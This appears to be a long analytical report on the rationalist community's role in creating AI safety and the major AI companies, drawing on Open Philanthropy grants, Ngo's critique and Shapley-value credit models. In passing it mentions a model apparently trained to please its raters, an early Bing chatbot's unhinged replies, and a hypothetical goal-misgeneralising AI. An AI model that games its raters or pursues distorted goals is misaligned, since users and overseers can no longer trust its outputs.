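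Karnofsky had known the rationalists' argument for seven years before it changed his priorities. He was finally persuaded when he discovered that the experts had no strong reply. The evidence for that came from Bostrom's readers, Russell and the people at the Puerto Rico conference, after MIRI had failed for years to win comparable endorsements. But Open Philanthropy acknowledges that informal conversations with MIRI contributed to its decisions to investigate AI risk and eventually to make it a focus area.

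Karnofsky gave "the effective altruism community" much of the credit for drawing attention to the problem, which can make the rationalists' part look smaller than it was. The people he had in mind included Shulman and Michael Vassar, whom he met before anyone used the term "effective altruism". He called them "pre-effective-altruists" and associated them mainly with posts on Overcoming Bias and later LessWrong. Under this report's definitions, many of them were rationalists.

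### What Open Philanthropy paid for

MIRI's grants are easiest to judge beside some of the others that Open Philanthropy made. The figures marked "about" or "almost" are Ngo's approximations.

| Date | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute, for research grants | about $1 million |
| 2016 | MIRI, for one year | $500,000 |
| Around 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | about $5 million |
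| 2017 | MIRI, over three years | $3.75 million |
| 2017 | Various university groups | almost $10 million |
| 2017 | OpenAI | $30 million |
| 2019 | MIRI, over two years | $2.65 million |
| 2020 | MIRI | $7.70 million |
| 2022 | Lightcone, for an event venue | $4.5 million |
| 2022 | Alignment Research Center, over two years | $1.25 million |
| 2023 | Lightcone | $3 million |

Ngo correctly stresses that MIRI received less than 10% of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding in 2017, but the share is low mostly because of the grant to OpenAI. Without that grant, MIRI's share of the 2017 funding in the table would be about 27%.

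His comparison also omits later grants. MIRI received $2,652,500 in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), and $7,703,750 the following year. These two grants were more than twice what it had received in 2016 and 2017, and brought the total of its four general grants to about $14.6 million. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, received two more large grants, listed in Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Support*. Even so, all six grants to MIRI and Lightcone total about $22 million, less than OpenAI received in a single grant. Christiano's Alignment Research Center, whose November 2022 grant appears in Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Center*, was one of the newer groups competing for the same money. It worked on methods that developers could use in existing machine learning systems.

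Ngo thinks prestige explains the early pattern. In his view, Karnofsky had been misled about AI for eight years because he relied on prestige, and then immediately gave most of the money to prestigious institutions. But Open Philanthropy also examined MIRI's research in unusual detail before the first grant. MIRI chose five recent results it considered noteworthy. Christiano, Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt, who wrote *Concrete Problems* with two others, shared most of the internal reviewing, and seven computer science professors and a graduate student were the outside reviewers. Daniel Dewey, by then on Open Philanthropy's staff, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research programme.

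Open Philanthropy compared the five results to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. The advisers agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. For these reasons, Open Philanthropy rejected a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers.

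The review has weaknesses as evidence. MIRI had predicted that, without much longer discussions, the reviewers would probably be unimpressed even if it had made real progress. The four internal advisers also favoured a different kind of research. However, Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work, so the judgment cannot be explained simply by outsiders failing to understand it.

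Ngo describes the $500,000 as to a significant extent a "participation grant", which repaid MIRI for the time it had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy gave this as one reason but wrote that it would not have justified the full amount. It also wanted to support an unusual approach in case its own assessment was wrong. And its advisers and decision-makers generally agreed, unusually for a funder, that MIRI should receive something in recognition of its early work on value alignment, which it had been writing about in depth since 2001.

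In the same assessment, Open Philanthropy said it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to work on it in case people associated them with MIRI. Surveys of successful recruits miss this effect. If Open Philanthropy was right, MIRI helped cause some of the resistance that Karnofsky had mistaken for expert disagreement.

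The 2017 grant fits Ngo's explanation better. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017), a machine learning researcher whom others in the field generally considered outstanding had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or disproved. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research on balance, but raised its support to about half of the institute's budget. The review had helped MIRI more than its own arguments had, much as *Superintelligence* had helped its cause three years earlier.

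### The community around the money

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) treat the donors, rationalists and effective altruists as parts of a single community. They studied what they call the field's epistemic culture, meaning its members' shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They traced the origins of the ideas of effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety, then examined four activities through which the community develops those ideas and passes them on.

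The first activity is online community-building, which includes forums and career advice. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, finds the forums, decides on a career in AI safety and goes to work on language models at a technology company. The student keeps reading safety research on the forums and later realises that the same community is influencing companies, universities and governments. The second activity is forecasting the future of AI, the third is writing research papers, and the fourth is running prize competitions, which offer outsiders money to work on the community's questions. Ahmed and colleagues argue that these activities reinforce one another and that members who take jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations bring the community's ideas with them.

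Money speeds up the community's growth. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums to effective altruist and longtermist causes through the FTX Future Fund. Many of the fund's grants expanded the community, but it dissolved when his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt. The community survived losing one of its largest donors, which suggests that its growth did not depend on him, although Open Philanthropy still paid for much of the work.

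MIRI was also interested in at least one of the four activities before these newer funders arrived. In 2016 it told Open Philanthropy that it would like to put $5 million, about three times its income in the previous year, into prizes for open technical questions.

Ahmed and colleagues explain persuasively how the community maintains itself, but their study is less useful for dividing credit within it. They chose not to examine other groups in depth, including AI ethics researchers, so they cannot show how unusual these activities are. Academic disciplines also give career advice and award prizes. Because they treat the community as a single group, they also say little about the disagreement between MIRI and its largest funder. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* goes further and credits the culture Ahmed and colleagues describe with driving much of today's research and policymaking.

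### Whether the funders continued the founders' project

The funding can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, rationalists influenced the field through philanthropy, since Tallinn accepted the institute's argument directly and Karnofsky encountered it through people who read Overcoming Bias. In the second, effective altruists and their donors built a different field. The forum writer guneyulasturker says that AI safety emerged from the EA community, whose members made "the first significant efforts" to build it.

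The second account doesn't fit the dates well. MIRI had existed for 13 years when the term "effective altruism" came into prominent use. It had also supported the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, a programme for young people, before Open Philanthropy funded either. But if "significant" means large enough to pay for whole research groups at universities and companies, guneyulasturker has a stronger case.

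Ngo accepts much of the second account but sees it as grounds for complaint. MIRI had become a small part of the field that he believes it founded, and he argues that Open Philanthropy's money influenced even what people now mean by "AI alignment". He objects less to the field having one dominant funder than to that funder's agenda being in "so much conflict with the agenda of the founders of the field". MIRI wanted a new science of intelligent agents, while Open Philanthropy and its advisers preferred research on the machine learning systems that companies were already building. Ngo thinks that MIRI's early warnings were strong evidence that it understood the problem deeply, and that Open Philanthropy should have given it more money than it could use.

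He admits that readers might suspect him of self-interest, because he now works on agent foundations. He also says he was fairly dismissive of it for his first five years in AI safety.

Wei Dai, whose comment Karnofsky had quoted in 2012, replied that Ngo gave too little weight to MIRI's own poor strategy. For years MIRI had planned to have a small team, with perhaps a single philosopher, build a Friendly AI that could improve itself. Dai argued that more money in 2016 would have paid for an attempt to do this. Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai pointed to its stated plan from around 2013 and said he could not remember or find a clear retraction until much later. He also cited a former employee who had told him that MIRI was recruiting for a serious attempt to build general AI. He conceded that by 2016 MIRI was moving towards more limited AI designed for particular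 tasks.

Karnofsky's writings support Dai's account of the earlier period. In 2012 he described MIRI as seeking to build Friendly AI itself. In 2016 he recalled that its staff had earlier thought they might create general AI well before anyone else, which was one reason he had doubted their judgment. Neither statement shows what MIRI would have done with a larger grant in 2016.

Ngo answered that MIRI's plan "failed gracefully". Its first step was to understand intelligent agents in theory, and if that step failed, the institute would not have built anything dangerous. He contrasted this with spending heavily on systems that nobody understood. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's caution, but it gives little reason to think a larger MIRI would have succeeded. One early contributor to agent foundations told Ngo that the subject was "an extremely fun field" with little connection to the AI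 systems people were now developing.

Ngo also agrees that the last decade has vindicated people who expected general AI to come from existing methods rather than a new theory of intelligence. In 2016, the advisers' main doubt about MIRI was how useful its research would be in that case. They may have been wrong about its usefulness, but they were right to take deep learning seriously when deciding what to fund.

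## The rationalists' part in founding the AI companies

In 2017, Open Philanthropy granted $30 million to OpenAI, which released ChatGPT five years later and helped set off a commercial race to build more powerful AI. This complicates the case for crediting the rationalists. Their warnings may have persuaded some people to work on safety and others to build the technology, and some people did both. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each had at least one founder who knew the argument about dangerous superintelligence before the company existed. It is harder to say whether each company would have existed without that argument, and the evidence differs in each case.

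### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Legg had the clearest link to the rationalists. Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, writes in *What just happened?* that Legg was an early LessWrong user and had given talks about the risk from AGI before he started the company.

Hassabis and Legg both spoke at the Singularity Institute's 2010 conference, the Singularity Summit. According to the usual account, Yudkowsky then introduced them to Peter Thiel, who became DeepMind's first major investor. The talks and the investment are documented, but the evidence that the introduction was important comes from people's later accounts. Ngo's view that Thiel's respect for Yudkowsky mattered is plausible, because few investors in 2010 would have considered a company with no product and AGI as its goal. But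 Thiel already supported the conference where Hassabis and Legg spoke, so they might have met him without an introduction.

Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind through his fund, which joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. He has corrected people who describe him as one of its original funders.

The rationalists have a stronger claim to credit for DeepMind's early funding than for its purpose. Hassabis had his own scientific reasons for wanting to build AGI. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter listed him, Hinton, Bengio and Ilya Sutskever among the people who would have been working on AI even if the forum had never existed.

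### OpenAI

OpenAI began partly as a reaction to Google's purchase of DeepMind in 2014. In early 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote two blog posts about superhuman AI. NonZero Newsletter describes his worry as the familiar one that a superintelligence able to survive and improve itself without people might discard them. He also hoped that superintelligence could help people upload their minds and live forever in computers. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and thanked people including Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for reading drafts. So he was in touch with MIRI in the year he co-founded OpenAI, though he could have taken the argument from Bostrom.

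Elon Musk had recommended the same book the previous summer. He and Hassabis both attended the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, and OpenAI launched that December. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show that anyone started a company because of what they heard there.

The founders also distrusted DeepMind. According to Windows Central, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who quit OpenAI in 2024, said that Musk, Altman and Sutskever wanted a "countervailing force" because they did not trust Hassabis with so much power. Kokotajlo was not at OpenAI when it started, so his account is second-hand, but he cited emails that came out in Musk's lawsuit against the company, in which members of the founding team worried that Hassabis could use AGI to become a dictator. In another of the emails, from May 2015, Altman told Musk that people almost certainly could not stop the development of AI,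 so it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first.

These emails are better evidence than later interviews because the founders wrote them privately and at the time. They also show that OpenAI's founders were reacting to DeepMind, so if the rationalists were necessary to DeepMind, they have some responsibility for OpenAI as well. But someone could fear Google controlling AI without accepting Yudkowsky's theories.

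Altman himself has given Yudkowsky much more credit than this. On 3 February 2023 he wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reprinted in Smoking Robot, 2023). He said that Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was far from respectable, and been "critical in the decision to start openai".

Altman had no part in DeepMind's funding, so he was repeating what others had told him about it. He helped start OpenAI, but he did not say how Yudkowsky had influenced the decision. He also had a reason to exaggerate. Two months earlier Yudkowsky had more or less blamed Altman and his peers for humanity's coming destruction, and Smoking Robot read the post as Altman's retaliation. Yudkowsky wants AGI stopped, so calling him its greatest accelerator was not a compliment. The ranking is impossible to check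 and probably partly a joke at his expense. The claim that his writing drew people towards AGI is more believable, because Legg's history fits it.

### Anthropic

Dario Amodei's contact with the rationalists is much better documented. Alexander dates Amodei's first discussions of the risk to 2013, but Amodei was already arguing about it in May 2011, when he joined the phone call between Tallinn and Karnofsky about the Singularity Institute. Tallinn compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that the ideas of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what happened. He said there might be no bomb, or it might look quite different from what people expected, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off.

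The longer conversation took place on 27 October 2013. MIRI (2014) lists five participants: Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser from MIRI; Karnofsky; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Amodei, a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. The published text is an edited paraphrase of a recording, and all five approved the summary of their disagreements. It is very good evidence of what Amodei thought at the time.

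In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Karnofsky opens by saying that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often told each other they couldn't believe how bad MIRI's strategy was. Yudkowsky described an AI that was supposed to make people happy and instead filled the universe with smiling faces. Amodei and Steinhardt found this kind of failure implausible. They also thought it should not be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions, whereas Yudkowsky expected such systems to be opaque at first.

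Amodei raised a case closer to the AI that companies later built, in which Google, within 10 or 20 years, trained a neural network to see about as well as the human visual cortex. He asked whether it would be unsafe to put that network inside a Friendly AI just because nobody understood its inner workings. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy with it if the learning algorithm was well understood and the network made no decisions about how to act, though he doubted it would be much use. He worried far more about any part that could change the system's own code, because one mistake there could permanently alter its goals.

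They also disagreed about how to recruit researchers. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve at least half of a problem before academics could work on it. Amodei told him that this was "the wrong thing to be trying to do", and that people were smart enough to do the rest if MIRI explained in plain English what the problems were and why they mattered. Three years later he was the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did almost exactly that. When Yudkowsky said that other people lacked some of the mental skills the work required, Amodei asked for an example from outside Friendly AI, because without one the argument was circular.

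The conversation is good evidence that Amodei knew MIRI's ideas firsthand three years before that paper and took them seriously enough to spend hours discussing them. But he rejected so much of what he heard that the conversation is poor evidence that he got his own approach from MIRI. He also seems to have come to the conversation through Karnofsky, and MIRI described all three visitors as members of the effective altruism community.

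In July 2017 Amodei, then at OpenAI, told an 80,000 Hours interviewer that the safety team so far consisted of himself and Paul Christiano. He feared an arms race between AI companies and hoped to get them to cooperate. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), from the same month, reports his view that the most valuable safety research also helps to solve present-day problems, and that researchers can pursue it like any other machine learning. This belief made safety research easy to do inside a company but hard to tell apart from the company's ordinary work.

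Amodei hired a former public-interest lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley proposed a coalition of AI companies that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. He later told the *New Yorker* that in a meeting, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept asking how they could raise more money and win. This is only Hedley's recollection, but Alexander counts the incident among several that turned Amodei against Brockman. Amodei and a group of colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021.

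### Ngo's charge against the safety researchers

Ngo focuses less on who started the companies than on what safety researchers did inside them. In *What just happened?* he argues that they helped all three companies push towards AGI in the name of safety. He calls their outlook "pragmatic alignment", and says they justified almost any project by its expected consequences and were very reluctant to criticise powerful people who misused such arguments. He includes himself among them. He worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, so he saw some of these events himself. For others he relies on what colleagues told him and on two recent books about the companies, Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*.

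At OpenAI, Christiano, Jan Leike and Geoffrey Irving each had a theory of how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Ngo thinks these theories had little effect on what the company built. Christiano and his colleagues began with agents that learned simple tasks from human feedback. OpenAI's researchers later applied the method to language models, eventually producing InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Ngo thinks a far-sighted researcher interested only in capabilities would have done very little of this work differently.

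Meanwhile, Amodei pushed for bigger language models and led the training of GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. He told Hao in 2019 that he wanted a model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation with people about their values. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems* with Amodei, led work on WebGPT, which could browse the internet. Ngo remembers him presenting it as an alignment project, arguing that a model that could look things up would be more honest. Several safety-minded researchers joined. Someone who was on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", and as far as Ngo knows, it inherited much of WebGPT's code.

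The pattern at DeepMind was similar but started later. Legg had set up an AGI safety team and a secretive team to build AGI, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team". Neither had much influence, and Hassabis doubted that a system could learn enough from language alone. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and, according to Mallaby, persuaded his new colleagues that they were already in a race. In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and Irving later led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback. Hassabis has said he did not expect the method to work because it seemed too easy, but that the untrained networks "were not that compelling to talk to".

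Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose AI assistant as a laboratory for alignment. Ngo objects that the company had no assistant that needed aligning, and built the predecessor of its commercial product, Claude, in order to have something to align.

Some researchers defended this sort of work by warning of an overhang. If AI progress is slow while computers keep getting cheaper, somebody may later catch up in one sudden jump. On this view, early progress uses up the easy gains and makes later progress smoother. Christiano has argued that it is much better for the training runs that produce transformative AI to cost $10 billion than $1 billion. Ngo calls such arguments slippery because each person assumed that something other than their own work would limit progress. Safety researchers found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public awareness, until hardly any limits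 remained. Altman also said that faster progress would reduce the overhang. When Ngo heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would make the supposed problem worse, he concluded that Altman had been lying.

Ngo argues that people who repeatedly produce the opposite of what they say they want should not have great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them to account. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world, so he doesn't have to prove that it was. But he still has to show that the researchers were deceiving themselves, and he can't observe their motives.

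Some details are also disputed. Mallaby names Christiano among those who favoured the aggressive scaling of GPT-2, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported it. Ngo originally wrote that Amodei had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's paper on scaling laws, which describe how language models improve with size, data and computing power. He withdrew the claim after one reader pointed out that OpenAI had delayed the paper for about six months and another said they had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it.

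### Christiano's defence and other replies

Christiano had answered some of these charges before Ngo made them. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023), he said that he still stood behind his reasons for working on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) between 2017 and 2020. He thought that copying good examples worked nearly as well and that RLHF made little difference to companies' profits. He argued that ChatGPT had caused a sensation because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models already were, and that people would have found this out sooner or later. He also argued that a safety community that avoided every problem whose solution might make AI useful would be badly placed to put its own ideas into practice.

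A critic in the discussion of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* was "very confused" by this, since human feedback seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. The critic argued that a product like ChatGPT was not bound to appear at that time, because no other company focused on capabilities, except possibly Anthropic, had set up the necessary training. The critic guessed that ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra research spending. The critic put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half, but it was closer to two and a half years. This helps the argument, because competitors had even longer to do the same thing and did not.

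Christiano answered that two successive OpenAI models, one tuned only on examples and the next with human feedback, differed modestly. Ngo relies on the experiment in which raters preferred a small InstructGPT model to a much larger model. Beth Barnes, another safety researcher, told him that this result probably overstates the benefit, since OpenAI had trained the small model to please that kind of rater. Ngo conceded that it could overstate the benefit by a lot. He also mentions an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was not trained with human feedback and produced fairly unhinged replies. None of this shows how long companies would have taken to find a substitute.

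Sam Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic working on supervising advanced AI, gave Ngo the most substantial reply. He thinks alignment research inevitably makes AI more commercially valuable, because the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. So its having sped up capabilities doesn't settle whether it did more harm than good. He also argued that things could be worse, since present models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't, and they reason in ordinary language that people can read. Marks gave some of the credit to the choice of language models over other routes to AGI, a choice that safety researchers had encouraged. Ngo agreed that much had gone better than expected but attributed most of it to luck. Marks accepted that the arguments about overhangs looked bad or half-baked in retrospect.

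Another commenter defended a version of those arguments, saying that faster work now brings dangerous AI sooner but leaves less spare hardware when it arrives, so the final and most dangerous stage takes longer. Someone replied that companies had spent years using up the spare hardware just before the steepest rise in hardware investment, which was close to the worst possible timing.

Other readers thought Ngo had the wrong explanation. One argued that advanced capabilities were already easy to achieve, because organisations with no connection to the safety community had been training larger networks since 2012 and mainly needed to continue. Building a bigger model is a clearer task than solving alignment, so it isn't surprising that people who attempted both made more progress on building models. This commenter put the safety community's effect at no more than 24 to 48 months. Another wrote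 that AI "will be built by people who build AI", so it is better if those people worry about extinction. Without them, the companies would have had leaders who never mentioned the danger.

### Months or decades

In early 2023, three years before Ngo, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, reached a gloomier conclusion. While he and Ben Pace were closing their organisation's offices for people working on AI risk, he wrote that the rationalist and effective altruist communities had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He said he would feel better about a world without any of them, though he was quite uncertain.

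Readers who agreed that the rationalists had sped up AI differed widely on how much. One had thought, after an earlier conversation, that Habryka meant more than a decade, not 6 to 48 months. The reply was that a decade was extreme, with perhaps a 3% chance of being right. Somebody else was "very angry" about what had happened and estimated five years. A fourth person had assumed people meant 10 to 40 years and was surprised the figure was so low. This person would not have given up LessWrong's whole history, including its explanation of the alignment problem, to get five years back.

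One reader thought that even if the rationalists had given AGI research a ten-year head start, AGI would have arrived less than four years later without them, because hardware would have kept improving. Video game sales would have kept funding better graphics chips, which happen to suit neural networks. As computing became cheaper, more people would have tried training large models until one impressed investors.

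The case for a larger estimate is that progress towards AGI depended on people who believed in it. *OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, etc. should shut down* argued that these people were still driving most of the progress, more than financial incentives or competition between countries, and that no major organisation outside the three companies had a solid plan for building AGI. Even after ChatGPT, rivals often waited for one of the three to demonstrate an approach before investing heavily in it. But those rivals may have been able to find the same approach themselves a little later. Nobody in this debate had a way to measure the delay, and the estimates mostly reflect how much each person thinks AI progress depends on a few unusual people.

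### Whether credit and blame come apart

People who want the rationalists to get credit for AI safety but not blame for the AI race usually argue that, without the rationalists, nobody would have worried about superintelligence but the race to build it would have happened anyway. One of Ngo's readers called a similar argument "accounting fraud" because it treats only the good effects as ones that would not have happened otherwise. Critics can make the reverse mistake by blaming Yudkowsky for OpenAI while insisting that concern about AI would have spread without him.

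There is a reasonable argument for treating the rationalists' influence on AI capabilities differently from their influence on safety. Building useful AI could be very profitable, while preventing a catastrophe long offered little money or prestige, so other people would probably have been more likely to take up the capabilities work than the safety work. This argument is much stronger for 2022, when several companies were training language models, than for 2010, when DeepMind was looking for its first investor. It also doesn't excuse anyone whose contribution to safety consisted of working at one of the companies. If Yudkowsky's writing helped bring OpenAI into existence, then it helped produce both the company's safety team and ChatGPT, and his later opposition to the company doesn't undo that.

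Responsibility also depends on what people intended and could foresee. Yudkowsky did not ask anyone to start OpenAI, whereas Amodei chose to train larger models. "The rationalists" is too broad a label for assigning responsibility, because Christiano, Amodei and Schulman made decisions that MIRI's staff often disagreed with. But the community can't fairly count such people as members for their safety papers and not for the products they build.

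A complete account would also include work that people decided not to do or publish. MIRI once kept its research private by default, for fear of helping others build AI. Jan Kulveit, who works on alignment in Prague, says that in early 2023 his group saw several ways to make language models more capable, including giving them space to write out their reasoning, and did not pursue them. The group received almost no credit for this and had trouble raising money. Another reader pointed out that such restraint is hard to reward because anyone can claim not to have done something.

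## What might have happened without the rationalists

Claims about what would have happened without the rationalists depend on which people and institutions writers imagine removing, and what they expect to take their place. Removing only Yudkowsky leaves Bostrom, Hanson's blog and several researchers who later became prominent. Removing MIRI, LessWrong and everyone who met through them leaves much less, and some writers remove Bostrom too. People who reach opposite conclusions have often removed different things.

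### Creating, hastening and changing a field

People can cause a field to exist, make it start sooner or change the form it takes. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus separately in the late seventeenth century, so mathematics would have had it even if one of them had never worked on it. But Newton worked it out about a decade earlier, and Leibniz devised the notation most students still learn.

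If the rationalists created the AI safety field, everything it has achieved counts towards their credit. If they only made it start sooner, they get credit just for the extra years, which may have added less than it seems. Ten people who start five years early do fifty person-years of work, which a field of 1,100 people can do in under three weeks. The early work is worth far more if later researchers build on it, or if newcomers need years of training. If the rationalists mainly changed the field's character, their credit depends on whether they changed it for the better.

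The sociologist Robert K. Merton argued in the early 1960s that it is normal for two or more people to make the same discovery independently once the earlier results are in place, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. A discovery may seem to belong to one person because rivals gave up after hearing that somebody had beaten them to it. Merton still thought some scientists were geniuses, in the sense that their discoveries would otherwise have taken many people to make.

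Several people can found the same field independently. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each did so with algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

The main ideas of AI safety also occurred to more than one person, though not always independently. Turing referred to Butler, and Vinge, as Burden et al. note, drew heavily on Good. Having an idea is much easier than founding a field on it. Merton's argument makes it likely that somebody else would have stated the orthogonality thesis sooner or later, but gives much less reason to expect that somebody else would have raised money and hired people to work on it.

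It is also hard to identify people who might have discovered the danger independently. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that anyone capable of doing so had probably already encountered Yudkowsky's version of it, so nobody knows how many such people there were. Someone who thought of founding a safety institute in 2008 and found that MIRI already existed probably left no record, such as the dated notes a mathematician may leave after losing a race to publish.

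### Dividing credit between substitutes

Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, points out that Newton and Leibniz both get zero counterfactual credit for calculus, because either would have invented it without the other. In his more troubling example, ten people each release a copy of a harmful AI model, and the first copy does all the damage. Each person can correctly say that the damage would have happened anyway, so by this measure nobody is responsible for it.

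The same thing happens in a simple model of the AI safety field. Suppose the field is worth 100 and needs funders and at least one source of warnings, either rationalists or academics. If the rationalists disappear, the academics still warn people and the field is still worth 100, so the rationalists' counterfactual credit is 0. The academics also get 0, for the same reason. The funders get 100, because there is no field without them.

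A group's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across the six orders in which the three groups could join. The middle column of this table covers the case just described, and the right-hand column covers one in which the academics alone would have produced a field worth only 80.

| Order of joining | Credit if academics could fully replace rationalists | Credit if the field without rationalists is worth 80 |
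|---|---|---|
| P, R, A | R 100 | R 100 |
| P, A, R | A 100 | A 80, R 20 |
| R, P, A | P 100 | P 100 |
| A, P, R | P 100 | P 80, R 20 |
| R, A, P | P 100 | P 100 |
| A, R, P | P 100 | P 100 |
| **Average** | **P 66.7, R 16.7, A 16.7** | **P 63.3, R 23.3, A 13.3** |

Sempere gets the same 66.7 and 16.7 for an organisation that has one job to fill and two equally good applicants.

If the field would be worth 80 without the rationalists, their counterfactual credit is 20. The academics still get 0 and the funders still get 100, so the three groups' credits add up to 120 for a field worth 100. The EA Forum entry *Shapley values* gives this kind of double counting as a reason to use Shapley values, which always add up to the total.

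If the actual field is worth 100 and the field without the rationalists would be worth *x*, their counterfactual credit is 100 − *x* and their Shapley value is 50 − *x*/3. If academics would never have raised the alarm, *x* is 0, so the rationalists' counterfactual credit is 100 and their Shapley value is 50. If the field would have been better without them, with *x* at 110, their counterfactual credit is −10, but their Shapley value is still 13.3. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what the field is worth. But both measures depend on *x*, and people who imagine a history without the rationalists are in effect guessing its value.

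The main objection to counterfactual credit is that it can leave nobody with credit for an achievement. A contributor can lose all credit because someone else was ready to help but never did.

Shapley values depend on how the contributors are grouped. Suppose the academics count as two groups, Oxford philosophers and computer scientists, and either could have raised the alarm alone. The rationalists' share then falls from 16.7 to 8.3 and the funders' rises to 75, although nothing in the history has changed. Sempere finds the same effect in an imaginary vaccination campaign in India, where a charity sends out reminders. The charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, but for about 45,000 if the government counts as ten agencies that are all necessary. The rationalists' share would likewise depend on whether Bostrom counts as a rationalist, an academic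 or a group of his own.

Shapley values can also give people credit for making no difference. One critic imagined a donor who could spend $5,000 to save three lives, but knew there was a 99.9% chance that somebody else would pay to save them anyway. The same money could save one life that nobody else would pay to save. Two interchangeable donors would split the credit for the three lives, so a naive calculation gives 1.5 lives for the first option and 1 for the second. The donor would then choose the first option, even though the second would do more good.

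*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism*, a post on the same forum, nevertheless calls the Shapley value the "indisputably correct" way to think about such cases. A reader immediately objected that the post oversold Shapley values as a guide to spending, but allowed that they might help to assign credit after the event. The objection applies less here, because a history of AI safety assigns credit in hindsight.

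But Shapley values also require imagining other histories. Counterfactual credit needs only one for each contributor, and even one is difficult to imagine. Shapley values require an estimate of what every possible combination of contributors would have achieved, which means seven combinations for three groups and more than a thousand for ten.

### The field without Yudkowsky

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who had doubted Leech's estimate of the academic contribution, gave one of the most specific guesses during an argument about whether anybody could replace Yudkowsky. In *Mo Putera's Shortform*, Putera had quoted an old passage in which Yudkowsky asked a colleague whether he knew anyone with clearly more natural intelligence, and the colleague named the mathematician John Conway. One reader replied that comparing intelligence missed the point, because people have many different abilities.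 The reader argued that plenty of people may be as impressive as Yudkowsky or Steve Jobs, but that neither man could have done the other's work and nobody could simply replace either of them.

Shlegeris agreed that nobody beats Yudkowsky at all the things he does best, such as taking strange but important ideas seriously and writing persuasive fiction. But he doubted that this made Yudkowsky irreplaceable, because a substitute would not have needed to resemble him. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei have both done well in similar jobs with different strengths. Amodei is a good machine learning researcher, while Altman began with far better connections in Silicon Valley.

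Without Yudkowsky, Shlegeris expected AI safety to be "somewhat but not incredibly different", though probably a good deal worse overall. Bostrom, Carl Shulman and their friends were already discussing the subject. He thought Shulman would still have met Karnofsky and talked to him about AI risk. Christiano would have come across the problem too, perhaps later, and without LessWrong he might have tried harder to write for the public. The early effective altruists would still have accepted the argument, but more slowly. Shlegeris was unsure whether they would have done more or less recruiting between 2016 and 2020, because they would have had less proof that recruiting could work but more promising people left to find.

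Shlegeris also thought the field's ideas would probably be better today. He could think this and still think the field would be worse off overall, because he rates Yudkowsky much higher for his writing and for raising the alarm early than for his thinking about AI. Others rate Yudkowsky's thinking higher. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* criticizes relying on his judgment but accepts that he developed many of the initial arguments. The early texts partly support Shlegeris, since other people usually stated the ideas first. But Yudkowsky's 2001 account of why nobody can write down human values in a paragraph was one of the better treatments of any of these ideas, and without it the field could well have had worse ideas for a while.

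The part of this scenario about Bostrom is the best supported, because he was arguing for giving machines safe values in 1998, while Yudkowsky was arguing against it. The part about Karnofsky is also fairly strong, because Bostrom's book and other experts' reaction to it finally changed his mind.

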